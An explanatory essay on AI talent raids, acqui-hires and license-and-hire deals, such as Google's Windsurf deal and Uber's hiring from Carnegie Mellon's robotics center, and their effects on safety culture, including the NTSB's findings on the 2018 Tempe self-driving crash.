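# Talent raids and acqui-hires in AI and their effect on safety culture

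## What talent raids, acqui-hires and safety culture are

Talent raids, acqui-hires and license-and-hire deals let a company take on a working team from another organization all at once, instead of recruiting its members one by one over years. Technology companies have long hired engineers this way. In artificial intelligence, the cases range from Uber's hiring at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics center in 2015 to the chipmaker Nvidia's deals in 2025 and 2026.

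Lawyers and economists have mostly studied how such deals affect competition and who gets paid. The deals also matter for safety, because some of what an AI developer's staff know about how its systems fail is not written down, and a team that leaves takes its share of that knowledge with it. Few researchers have measured the effect on safety, so most claims about it are inferred from individual cases.

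### Three ways to hire a team

In a talent raid, one employer hires many members of a team or laboratory within a short time, without buying the organization they work for. Each person resigns and signs a new contract. The employer gains no right to the code, patents or data the team worked on, and owes the old organization nothing. The old organization, which may be a company, a university or a nonprofit institute, keeps its debts, projects and commitments.

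An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. Hutchinson (2026) points out in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that the buyer also receives the assets and the legal entity, and every shareholder gets a proportional part of the price. But Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) describe some acqui-hires in which the buyer paid only for some of the assets and a promise not to sue, typically because the startup had failed to raise more money and was close to liquidation.

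In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer hires a startup's key people and pays to license its technology, while the startup survives as a separate company. It is also called a reverse acqui-hire, a quasi-merger or, in Hutchinson's coinage, a "pracquisition". *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, from the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, lists the usual parts: pay that rewards the team for staying with its new employer, a license to the startup's intellectual property, and a waiver in which the startup agrees not to sue over the hiring. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others. The startup's shares mostly stay with their existing owners, although Meta took 49% of the data-labeling company Scale AI in 2025.

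The share of staff who leave varies widely. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) gives figures ranging from about a quarter of employees at the robotics startup Covariant, which Amazon approached in 2024, to nearly all of the roughly seventy at Inflection AI, which Microsoft hired from the same year. The "remaining company" is whatever is left after these departures.

| | Talent raid | Acqui-hire | License-and-hire deal |
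|---|---|---|---|
| People | Many members of one team | The staff the buyer wants to keep | Founders and selected staff |
| Technology | Only what people know | Usually all of it | A license, usually non-exclusive |
| Shares | None | Usually all | None, or a minority stake |
| Debts and lawsuits | Stay behind | Usually pass to the buyer with the company | Stay with the remaining company |
| Duties to users | Stay behind | Pass to the buyer, who may close the product | Stay with the remaining company |

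The first and last rows matter most for safety. In an acqui-hire, the same company takes on both the people who built a system and the duty to look after its users, whereas a talent raid or license-and-hire deal can leave them with different companies.

### Google, Windsurf and Cognition

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, makes a code editor in which an AI agent writes and changes software as the user instructs. In early May 2025, OpenAI was reported to have agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. The purchase never closed. On July 11, after OpenAI's exclusivity period had ended, Google announced that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their colleagues were joining its AI division, Google DeepMind. Windsurf would remain an independent startup, according to Fortune's *The exclusivity on OpenAI's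 $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf* (2025).

Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) cites unnamed sources for the price of about $2.4 billion. Google said it was taking no stake but declined to discuss other terms. Reports differ on what the money was for. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* describes the whole sum as license fees, while ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* says it also covered compensation. This matters because compensation goes only to the people Google hired, whereas a license fee goes to the startup and can reach its shareholders as a dividend, as Walker (2025) explains in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*.

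Google paid four fifths of what OpenAI had bid for the entire company, and got a small group of people and a nonexclusive license to Windsurf's technology. It did not get the product, the brand, the customers or the shares. The comparison gives a rough idea of where buyers thought the value lay. SiliconANGLE (2025) put Windsurf's annualized sales at $82 million, so Google paid about 29 times a year's sales.

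Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed. Jeff Wang became interim chief executive, and investors received cash from the license fee while keeping their equity, according to Board Stewardship's *Windsurf Co-Founders Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen & Team To Join Google DeepMind*. Startup employees earn their shares over several years ("vesting") and commonly earn none until they have worked for a year (the "cliff"). Windsurf employees who had joined within the past year reportedly got nothing from Google's deal, according to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. Carta's *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* corrected an earlier, more pessimistic post. People with vested shares would apparently be paid for them, but it was unclear what would happen to unvested shares.

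Cognition, a rival that makes the coding agent Devin, then agreed to buy Windsurf. It first called Windsurf after five o'clock that Friday and signed the agreement on Monday morning, according to the Cognition executive Russell Kaplan in *Cognition AI to Acquire Windsurf After Google Licensing Deal*. The purchase included Windsurf's intellectual property, product, brand, business and people, according to Cognition's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025). The companies did not disclose a price. In a statement quoted by Analytics India Magazine, Cognition promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds, with vesting cliffs waived and vesting accelerated for work already done.

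What remained of Windsurf was therefore an independent company for a single weekend. In *The company is not the capability*, Obhan and Chimni (2026) treat Windsurf as one company with two buyers and conclude that owning a firm or its code does not secure the ability to keep improving its product. The same could be true of the ability to keep a product safe, but the Windsurf coverage dealt with money and ownership. It did not establish whether the engineers who best understood how the coding agent failed went to Google or to Cognition.

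### Why the parties agree to it

Speed is the most commonly cited reason for license-and-hire deals. Hutchinson notes that the buyer has no merger agreement to negotiate and no waiting period between signing and closing. OpenAI had been trying to buy Windsurf for two months when Google hired the founders. McKee and Alhorr (2026), in *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, also give speed as the main driver, and add that the buyer avoids the target's liabilities and unwanted assets. Speed matters more because talent is scarce. Few researchers have worked on the most advanced systems, as Fridman observes, and a team that already works well together is even harder to find.

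Commentators disagree about merger review, in which a competition authority examines a deal. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) requires companies to report large mergers to the US authorities before closing, and companies have treated license-and-hire deals as falling outside it. Broughman and colleagues argue that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta chose this structure to get around antitrust law, not to save time or money. The startups in the deals they studied were worth a billion dollars or more and were not about to fold, so in their view a formal purchase would have been worth the time and money. Competition on the Merits replies that the authorities can investigate and sue whether or not anyone files a report. On its account, buyers gain an early and certain closing. They also gain a better position in court, because judges tend to want proof of actual harm before they condemn a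 completed deal.

Both sides accept that this deal structure avoids the waiting period, but they disagree about whether companies would choose it even if it didn't. Google's conduct does not settle the question. Four months before the Windsurf deal, Google agreed to buy the cybersecurity company Wiz outright for $32 billion, so it was willing to face review when it wanted an entire business. Google may have picked each structure to suit what it wanted, but it may just as well have expected more trouble in review over an AI startup than over a security firm.

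Founders who join a big company get large pay packages and computing power they could not otherwise afford. They can also stop raising money, which the founders of the AI startup Adept had reportedly tired of before they went to Amazon in 2024. Custom used to keep founders from simply quitting. Hutchinson recounts a 2013 argument by the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky that selling a startup carried more prestige in Silicon Valley than quitting it, and that founders wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. The license fee preserves some of that custom. It also lets a startup's board present the arrangement as a genuine commercial deal and, in effect, buys off investors who might otherwise sue the directors for neglecting their duties.

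How well investors do depends on the deal. The reported Windsurf terms contradict the claim in Foley & Lardner's *What is the Impact for Silicon Valley Innovation?* that these arrangements return no meaningful capital to investors. Adept's backers got back the $414 million they had put in. Investors in Prompt AI, whose staff Apple hired in 2025, recovered less than they had invested, according to a press report cited in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025). Investors who bought in late, at the highest valuation, have the most to lose. Even so, a modest payment soon after investing can be better than a long wait for a startup whose founders want to leave. Ordinary employees have the least bargaining power, because the buyer and the founders decide who joins the buyer.

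### Safety culture and tacit knowledge

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and its use spread faster than people agreed on its meaning. The group's later report, IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4, defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at a nuclear plant overriding priority and as much attention as their significance warrants. Others have built on this definition. The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions nuclear plants. For an AI company, a plainer definition is the shared values, habits and procedures that determine how an organization notices, reports and acts on danger.

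INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the attitudes of the staff working within it. The framework includes a written safety policy, clear lines of responsibility, enough experienced people to do the work without undue haste, and, in large organizations, an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. The framework is not enough if people follow it mechanically, so staff also need what INSAG-4 calls a questioning attitude. INSAG expected every organization to say it already behaved this way, so it added a long set of questions about visible signs, such as what managers check, what they reward, and what happens after an error.

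In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason broke safety culture into parts that are easier to look for. In a reporting culture, people tell others about their own errors and near misses. They do this only in a just culture, where everyone knows the line between honest mistakes, which are not punished, and recklessness, which is. In a flexible culture, authority passes in an emergency from the most senior person to the one who knows most about the problem. In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions from what is reported and make the changes, even expensive ones.

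Mass hiring should affect some of these parts more than others. An incident form remains available even if the whole staff leaves, but people may stop filing reports if they did so because they trusted a manager who has left. Authority cannot pass to the person who knows most about a problem if that person now works for another company.

Much of what a company loses in such cases is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people haven't written down and pass on mainly by working together. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Suppose, for example, that a company tests whether its chatbot will give out instructions for making a poison. Testers send the chatbot 1,000 requests, and a second model, the grader, marks each answer as harmful or as a refusal. It marks 20 as harmful, so the company records a failure rate of 2%. An engineer who has run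 the test for a year distrusts that number because she has noticed that the grader counts nearly any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even when the instructions follow. She reads the 980 supposed refusals and finds that one in twenty contains the instructions. That adds 49 harmful answers and brings the true failure rate to 6.9%.

If she leaves, the test, the grader and the dashboard stay and keep producing a reassuring 2%. She could have written down the flaw she found, but it is harder to write down what made her suspicious or which result she would doubt next.

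US competition law already treats some knowledge of this kind as property. When companies must sell part of a business to win approval for a merger, court orders and settlements list what they must transfer. Fridman found "safety procedures" on several such lists, in cases involving brewing, agricultural chemicals and cinemas. She also found an order for a food distributor that covered the "unwritten knowledge of employees". She argues from this that a company that hires a startup's core team has acquired an asset. The orders show that lawyers can name unwritten knowledge in a contract, but not whether that knowledge still works after the move. None of her examples comes from AI safety.

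### What the hiring might do to safety

The most direct possible harm is to the company that loses staff. People who know how its system fails leave, while the system and its users stay. One would then expect the company to test less, respond more slowly to incidents or let its voluntary safety commitments lapse. These commitments are public promises, not required by law, to test its models or limit their risks. Timing alone would not prove that the hiring was to blame, because a startup that is running out of money tends to lose staff and cut safety work in the same months, and it might have cut the safety work even if nobody had left. It is more useful to know what the company was doing before anyone left, and whether those who left had done the safety work.

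Hiring a team this way could strengthen or weaken safety culture at the company that hires it. A buyer that puts the newcomers to work on testing and gives them authority gains what the other organization lost. If it assigns them to products, their knowledge of failures may go unused. A large group of newcomers with looser habits could also weaken the safety culture of the team it joins. Sometimes a company hires people chiefly so that rivals cannot, which economists call talent hoarding. Caminade and colleagues review theoretical work on that risk, but a model of how hoarding could happen is not evidence that a given buyer did it.

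Talent raids and acqui-hires may also weaken research norms, the field's shared expectations about publishing, sharing tools and reporting problems. Researchers who published their methods may move to an employer that keeps such work private, and laboratories that fear a raid have a reason to say less about who does what. Researchers can test this by comparing publication records before and after a move. They also need to compare them with the records of people who stayed, because AI companies might have become more secretive over the same years for commercial reasons.

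Talent raids and acqui-hires could weaken outside scrutiny in two ways. First, universities and nonprofit institutes lose people who might have checked companies' claims or advised governments. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry had already risen from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to figures Fridman quotes. Second, a deal that skips merger review closes before a competition authority has reviewed the documents. The harm to safety in this case is indirect, because competition authorities look for harm to competition and do not inspect a company's safety tests.

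The opposing hypothesis is that moving people spreads good practice. If tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work together, hiring may be the best way to carry it from one company to another, and a team that moves as a group can keep its habits intact. The new employer may also have resources that a startup lacks, such as money for a separate safety unit or enough experienced staff to work without rushing. Our hypothetical engineer would know nothing about her new employer's grader on her first day, but she would probably ask to read the refusals. Meanwhile, her old company would still be reporting 2%. A single deal can therefore improve safety at one company and damage it at another, so assessing its full effect requires evidence from both.

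## Uber's hiring from Carnegie Mellon's robotics center, 2015

In early 2015 the ride-hailing company Uber hired about 40 people from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), part of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, to work on self-driving cars. This was a talent raid, so the university kept the center's projects and client obligations. Carnegie Mellon later disclosed much more than Uber did, including the center's income and staff numbers, which makes the case useful for judging how a raid affects the organization that loses people.

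NREC builds robots for paying clients, from combat vehicles to a machine that sorts strawberries. Carnegie Mellon had worked on self-driving cars for longer than almost anyone. In 2007 its team won a driverless race run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Boris Sofman, a robotics entrepreneur who had studied at Carnegie Mellon, said in Popular Science's *Uber Powerful* that Uber had gone to the one place outside Google with all the right people.

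### The partnership and the departures

People began leaving NREC in January, first a few software developers and then a whole team. On February 2, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) and Uber announced a "strategic partnership". Uber would open an Advanced Technologies Center nearby, work with the university's staff and students on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, and pay for faculty chairs and graduate fellowships. The announcement did not mention that Uber was hiring NREC's staff.

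In March, NREC named Herman Herman as director to succeed Tony Stentz, who had worked there since 1997. Stentz was to keep leading work on CHIMP, a disaster-response robot, for a transition period and then take leave "to pursue new technical opportunities" (NREC, 2015). He went to Uber. One researcher told The Wall Street Journal that Uber had offered some scientists hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet* (Kell, 2015).

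Other departing employees also stayed on part-time to finish their projects, according to a May 2015 Verge article later reposted by Tech News Tech Gadgets (2018). An unnamed insider complained that nobody checked whether these people were working for the university or for Uber, or what intellectual property they took with them. This is one person's account, and neither Uber nor the university responded to it directly. But one would expect this problem in a talent raid, where there may be no purchase agreement or license to settle who owns unfinished work.

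*Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships* (Walters, 2015) announced in September that the money would fund one faculty chair and three fellowships in robotics. Some faculty members saw the gift as an attempt to make amends, and Herman thought Uber had realized what its hiring had done. However, Uber had promised in February to fund chairs and fellowships, so it may have been planning such a gift all along.

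By March 2016, Uber and Carnegie Mellon had not worked together on a single project, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). Andrew Moore, dean of the School of Computer Science, said they simply hadn't gotten around to it. Uber had meanwhile started a similar partnership with the University of Arizona, where research was already underway. It had hired no staff from the Arizona college involved and made no gift. The contrast suggests that the hiring raid hindered collaboration in Pittsburgh, although two universities are too few to prove it. By 2019, however, Uber was funding projects on Carnegie Mellon's campus, according to the university.

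### How many people left

Reports say Uber hired either 40 or about 50 people from a center of either 100 or 150. Kell, again citing the Journal, breaks the 40 down into six principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, and 34 engineers. Fortune divides them into four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians. These breakdowns are compatible, because a principal investigator need not be a professor.

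The Verge reported that Uber hired about 50 people "from Carnegie Mellon", which it called a third of NREC's staff. The extra ten may have come from elsewhere in the university. An early TechCrunch report, quoted by NBC Bay Area, put Uber's hires at more than fifty senior scientists from Carnegie Mellon and NREC combined. The early reports may also have counted people who received offers but never moved.

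The Verge's fraction implies that the center had a total staff of about 150, and Popular Science gives that number for the center's researchers. Kell's "more than 100" covers only engineers and scientists. Uber therefore hired between a quarter and two fifths of the center, depending on who is counted. TechCrunch's source greatly exaggerated in saying that Uber had "cleaned out" the Robotics Institute, NREC's parent department. The institute had more than 800 people in 2014, including students and visitors, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

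### Why the center's income fell

NREC depended on contracts from companies, NASA and the military, which paid it to develop machines as far as working prototypes that could then become commercial products or be licensed to others. Popular Science estimated this income at $20 million a year, while the university put it at an average of $27 million a year for the fiscal years 2011 to 2015.

A few senior people brought in most of this work. NREC called them commercialization specialists, and The Verge compared them to law firm partners because they won the projects and helped build the robots. Six of the eight listed on NREC's website went to Uber. A seventh, Herman, became director, leaving one specialist in the role.

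Carnegie Mellon also stood to lose millions of dollars in federal research money because the scientists chosen for the funding had left, according to TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center*. The Robot Report counted $13 million in contracts, plus federal grants, that no longer had senior staff to oversee them. General Motors' agreement was with the university as a whole, and a company spokesman said the departures would not affect it.

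NREC's project income was projected to drop to $14 million in the fiscal year after the raid, about half the earlier average. The university expected it to recover only to $17 million the year after. Higher Ed Dive, summarizing the Journal's June 2015 reporting, put the lost research funding at more than $10 million and said the center needed to raise salaries immediately to prevent further departures.

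Income thus fell by a larger share than staff did on most counts, as one would expect if the people who left had brought in the work. Part of the drop might have happened anyway, because DARPA's disaster-robot contest, a source of money for CHIMP, ended in June 2015. But DARPA had offered leading teams only up to $1 million each to prepare for the final, so this explains little of a $13 million fall. Moore spoke of the "Uber crisis", according to TribLIVE. The evidence that the hiring caused the loss is therefore fairly strong.

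The damage also depended on how the departures were spread across projects. Herman told Motherboard in 2016 that a project was hard to continue if 90% of its team had left, but that a team of ten that lost two recovered quickly. NREC ended two projects after delivering what it had promised the clients, which may be why Moore could say that the center had not abandoned any research. CHIMP came third in the DARPA final in June 2015, as it had in the 2013 trials. Stentz was still due to lead that work during the transition, so the result may be better evidence for the value of a gradual handover than for the center's ability to cope without him.

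There is much less evidence about what happened to NREC's safety knowledge. In June 2015 the center advertised an "immediate need" for an engineer with significant experience of testing autonomous vehicles or systems for mining. It may have been replacing testing expertise it had lost, but a growing laboratory might have placed the same advertisement. Some of that expertise stayed. One employee, Bittner, had been test lead for the university's 2007 race team, moved to NREC in 2010 and later became its head of operations, safety and testing, according to a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University profile. None of this shows whether the people who left made Uber's cars safer. One of those cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

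### Secrecy and the robotics companies Google bought

Uber asked its new employees to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Popular Science. This limited what they could tell former colleagues, but NREC had not been a fully open laboratory either. Much of its work belonged to clients, and Herman said in 2016 that he could not discuss many of its newer projects. The move to Uber probably reduced openness less than it would have for researchers who mainly produced published papers. Nobody in the contemporary debate compared the recruits' publications before and after the move.

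Popular Science saw Uber's agreements as part of a wider pattern. Amazon and Apple were building robotics teams and keeping their work mostly secret, and Google had bought eight robotics companies in December 2013. *Google robotics* (Tobe, 2017) lists the eight, including Boston Dynamics, known for its walking robots; Meka Robotics, which made robots for academic researchers; Industrial Perception, whose vision system helped machines unload trucks; and the Japanese startup SCHAFT. Google bought these companies whole rather than raiding them for talent. Popular Science reported that all eight immediately stopped discussing their research.

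SCHAFT is the clearest example of what the public lost. It grew out of a University of Tokyo laboratory, and its two-legged robot won the December 2013 trials of DARPA's contest with 27 points out of 32, seven more than the runner-up, according to DARPA's records. DARPA created the contest in response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, to develop robots that could work in places too dangerous for people.

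In March 2014, SCHAFT gave up DARPA's funding and began paying its own way in the contest, according to DARPA's *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals* (2014). In June, DARPA (2014) announced that the team had withdrawn to concentrate on its first commercial product. Popular Science wrote that Google had pulled the team out. That is plausible, since Google owned SCHAFT by then, but DARPA described the choice as SCHAFT's own.

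When SCHAFT withdrew, other researchers lost the chance to see how the leading robot coped with the harder tests of the final, where robots had to work without safety lines and get up by themselves if they fell, in front of thousands of spectators. SCHAFT's decision to stop taking DARPA's money also let three more teams become finalists, and one of them, from South Korea's KAIST, won the $2 million prize. The contest continued without its best team, although KAIST might have qualified later by another route.

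SCHAFT later showed a new robot that could climb stairs and walk on rough ground, as Engadget reported from a technology summit in Japan, but no commercial product followed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, tried to sell SCHAFT to Japan's SoftBank along with Boston Dynamics. The SCHAFT sale reportedly failed because one or more employees refused to move, which suggests that staff can block the sale of a laboratory even when a company owns it outright. Alphabet then closed SCHAFT, according to Engadget's *Google is shutting down its SCHAFT robotics unit* (2018).

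Tobe quotes Bloomberg Businessweek's judgment that Google's purchases had set robotics back more than they advanced it. By 2017 none of the acquired companies had robots in use outside Alphabet's offices, and several of their leaders had left. Daniel Theobald, commenting on Tobe's article, argued that robotics takes years and that Google had been good for the field overall. Tobe granted that Google had advanced self-driving cars and research on robot arms, but said it had given the acquired teams no clear direction and too little time. On his account, poor management did much of the harm. The purchases mattered because they put so many teams under the same managers.

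### The argument over a "research drought"

William "Red" Whittaker, who directed Carnegie Mellon's Field Robotics Center, said in 2015 that senior researchers were discussing "the threat of a research drought". He was concerned that a company could instantly hire away people who had taken him ten years to train. If companies take experienced researchers faster than universities can train replacements, fewer people will be left to teach the next group, and the shortage will get worse.

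Rich Mahoney, director of robotics at the research institute SRI International, was more worried about what happened to people after they moved. He said hundreds of talented roboticists in Silicon Valley took no part in the wider robotics community. In his view, if a large company hired a block of talent and then failed to give them the right products to work on, it had only taken them "out of the market". Google's later record with its eight companies supports this concern better than Uber's does, because Uber had test cars on public roads within two years.

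Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford professor who founded Google's self-driving car project, thought the hiring was a sign of confidence in robotics. He said research papers were not enough, because somebody had to build products and bring them to market. Sofman said the average professor spent half their time writing grant proposals. Universities had produced the first self-driving cars, but it took Google's money and staff to test them at length on ordinary roads.

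Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that there was a brain drain and welcomed it. If people were moving from industry to universities instead, he said, "we're in the wrong field". He expected companies to discover that a complete product needs more basic research, which would bring universities more money. Martial Hebert, director of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, responded similarly, calling the need to reorganize "slightly negative" and the growth of a robotics industry "hugely important". Moore had himself left the university for Google, where he built up the Pittsburgh office before returning as dean.

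Le Goues, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, agreed in *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point* (2015) that the raid was mostly good for Pittsburgh, and saw it as the result of decades of public investment in research. She was more worried about undergraduates. A student could earn $15 an hour on a summer research project or $20,000 as an intern at Facebook, and the internship might lead to a job paying more than $100,000. Students who never try research are unlikely to choose it as a career. High pay in industry could thus attract students to computer science but draw them away from research, so Kumar could be right about enrollment but wrong about the supply of future professors.

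The two camps disagreed less than the word "drought" suggests. Whittaker also said that a technology should be judged by how far it gets into the real world, and that he had not spent his life on robots so that they could gather dust in a basement. It was unclear whether anyone would keep paying for the early work. Higher Ed Dive, summarizing a New York Times Magazine article, said that companies like Uber typically do not fund slow basic research. If so, the benefits Thrun described depend on universities continuing to do research that industry will use but does not fund.

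### What happened afterwards

NREC survived, but it is hard to say how quickly it recovered. In 2016 Herman told Motherboard that the center had been hiring steadily and had about 115 people. That was a net gain of only about five if it had started with 150 and lost 40, but if it had started with little more than 100, it had already replaced nearly everyone it lost. The slower recovery seems more likely, because the university still expected only $17 million in income for the following year.

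The center grew in the longer run. NREC now advertises more than 150 robotics experts and more than $700 million in total funding since its founding. In 2021 the university put that total at over half a billion dollars. The difference suggests that recent income may have reached $40 million a year, well above the average before Uber came, although both totals are rounded, come from promotional material and are not adjusted for inflation. Whittaker's drought did not last at this one center. Statistical studies of professors who leave for industry are a better test of whether it affected the field as a whole.

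Pittsburgh also benefited. Peter Rander, who had moved from NREC to Uber, co-founded the self-driving company Argo AI in 2016 with Bryan Salesky, who came from Google's car project. Drew Bagnell, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had also joined Uber, co-founded Aurora, another self-driving company, soon afterwards. Some of the talent and money came back to the university, as Hebert had hoped. Argo later paid for a laboratory there under Deva Ramanan, a Carnegie Mellon professor and Argo's head of machine learning.

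Carnegie Mellon's economic study of the center, *Robots in the Backyard*, appeared in 2021. According to Technical.ly, it found that more than half of NREC's former staff had stayed in the region and that NREC alumni had founded about 20 companies that were still active. Carnegie Mellon valued companies with ties to the center at more than $18 billion, while Technical.ly gave $25 billion for companies founded by its alumni. These figures cover 25 years of alumni, many of whom never worked for Uber, so they reflect the value of having NREC in the city more than the value of the raid.

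They also date from a high point for self-driving companies. Uber left the business after agreeing in December 2020 to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora. Argo shut down in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

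## Safety at Uber's self-driving unit and the 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle. The unit that built the car had started three years earlier with the engineers Uber hired in Pittsburgh, and federal investigators later judged its safety culture inadequate. The investigation, leaked emails and staff interviews provide unusually detailed evidence on whether expert hires bring a safety culture with them.

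### From a Pittsburgh team to 1,000 employees

Uber's self-driving project began with what would now count as a license-and-hire deal. At the end of 2014, Uber hired most of the staff of Carnegie Robotics, a small company, and licensed its technology, according to *Hitting the Books* (Davies, 2021). John Bares, who headed the company, had run NREC for thirteen years, and he helped Uber recruit his old colleagues there. Before joining, Bares and his team warned Uber that a self-driving car would be harder, costlier and slower to build than it seemed to expect.

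In August 2016 Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup, for $680 million, according to Fortune (2017). Anthony Levandowski and Lior Ron had founded Otto after leaving Google, and Korosec (2017) reported that fifteen engineers from Google's self-driving project had followed them. Levandowski soon took charge of Uber's whole self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called the driverless car problem "existential" for the company, according to Fortune (2017).

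In December 2016, Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco. Uber first blamed a human driver, but the software was at fault, according to Fortune (2018). By March 2017, at least 19 people had left ATG since the Otto purchase, according to a Recode report summarized in *Uber Suspends Arizona Self-Driving Tests after Crash* (Morris, 2017). Engineers from Carnegie Mellon disliked the change of leadership and doubted that it was ethical to deploy systems that nobody had thoroughly tested, while Levandowski was pushing hard for public demonstrations. Otto's former staff complained instead that they spent too little time on trucks, so the 19 did not necessarily leave over safety.

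Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, sued Uber and Otto in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before he resigned from Google. Eric Meyhofer replaced Levandowski as head of ATG in April, and Uber fired Levandowski on May 30. Robohub's *Uber regrouping after Levandowski firing* (2017) reports that Meyhofer had co-founded Carnegie Robotics and taught robotics at Carnegie Mellon. A member of the original Pittsburgh group therefore ran ATG for the eleven months before the crash. By the time of the crash, ATG had more than 1,000 employees in five locations.

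### The crash, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV to which ATG had added its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (laser-based distance measurement). A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car was traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

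The software detected an object, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally keep moving along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. Its goals for pedestrians also did not include crossing a road away from a crosswalk, which is what Herzberg was doing.

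| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
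| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked Herzberg until the car hit her. But each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movements and usually treated her as stationary. When it kept a classification long enough to build up a new movement history, it predicted that she would travel along the road with the traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

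Preventing the crash would now have taken harder braking than ATG's design allowed. In such an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. ATG had also programmed the car to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. When the delay ended, the system therefore sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

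The earlier errors probably mattered more than the one-second delay, which became the best-known detail of the crash. ATG also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. ATG later simulated the crash with newer software that kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for jaywalking. In the simulation, the system recognized her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and stopped the car before it reached her.

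The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving unit: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the decision of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment,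 and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### Safety management at ATG

ATG had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without any experience in safety management, so the same person was responsible for getting the testing done and for judging its risks. The nuclear industry's INSAG-4 report had recommended an independent safety unit.

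The NTSB compared ATG with a safety management system, a framework from aviation that includes written safety policies, risk assessment, regular checks that precautions are working, and training to make staff aware of them. ATG fell short on all of these. For instance, it had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator in the Tempe crash, before or after it. As far as investigators could tell, drugs played no part in her driving, but the lapse showed that ATG followed its own rules loosely.

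ATG also enforced its phone rule poorly. Operators were supposed to lose their jobs for using a phone while driving, but of the 18 ATG caught on its in-car cameras between April 2017 and February 2018, it fired nine and gave the other nine more training. Supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had already reported a problem. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, and investigators found no evidence that any supervisor had reviewed footage of the operator involved in the crash before it happened. ATG had given her a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

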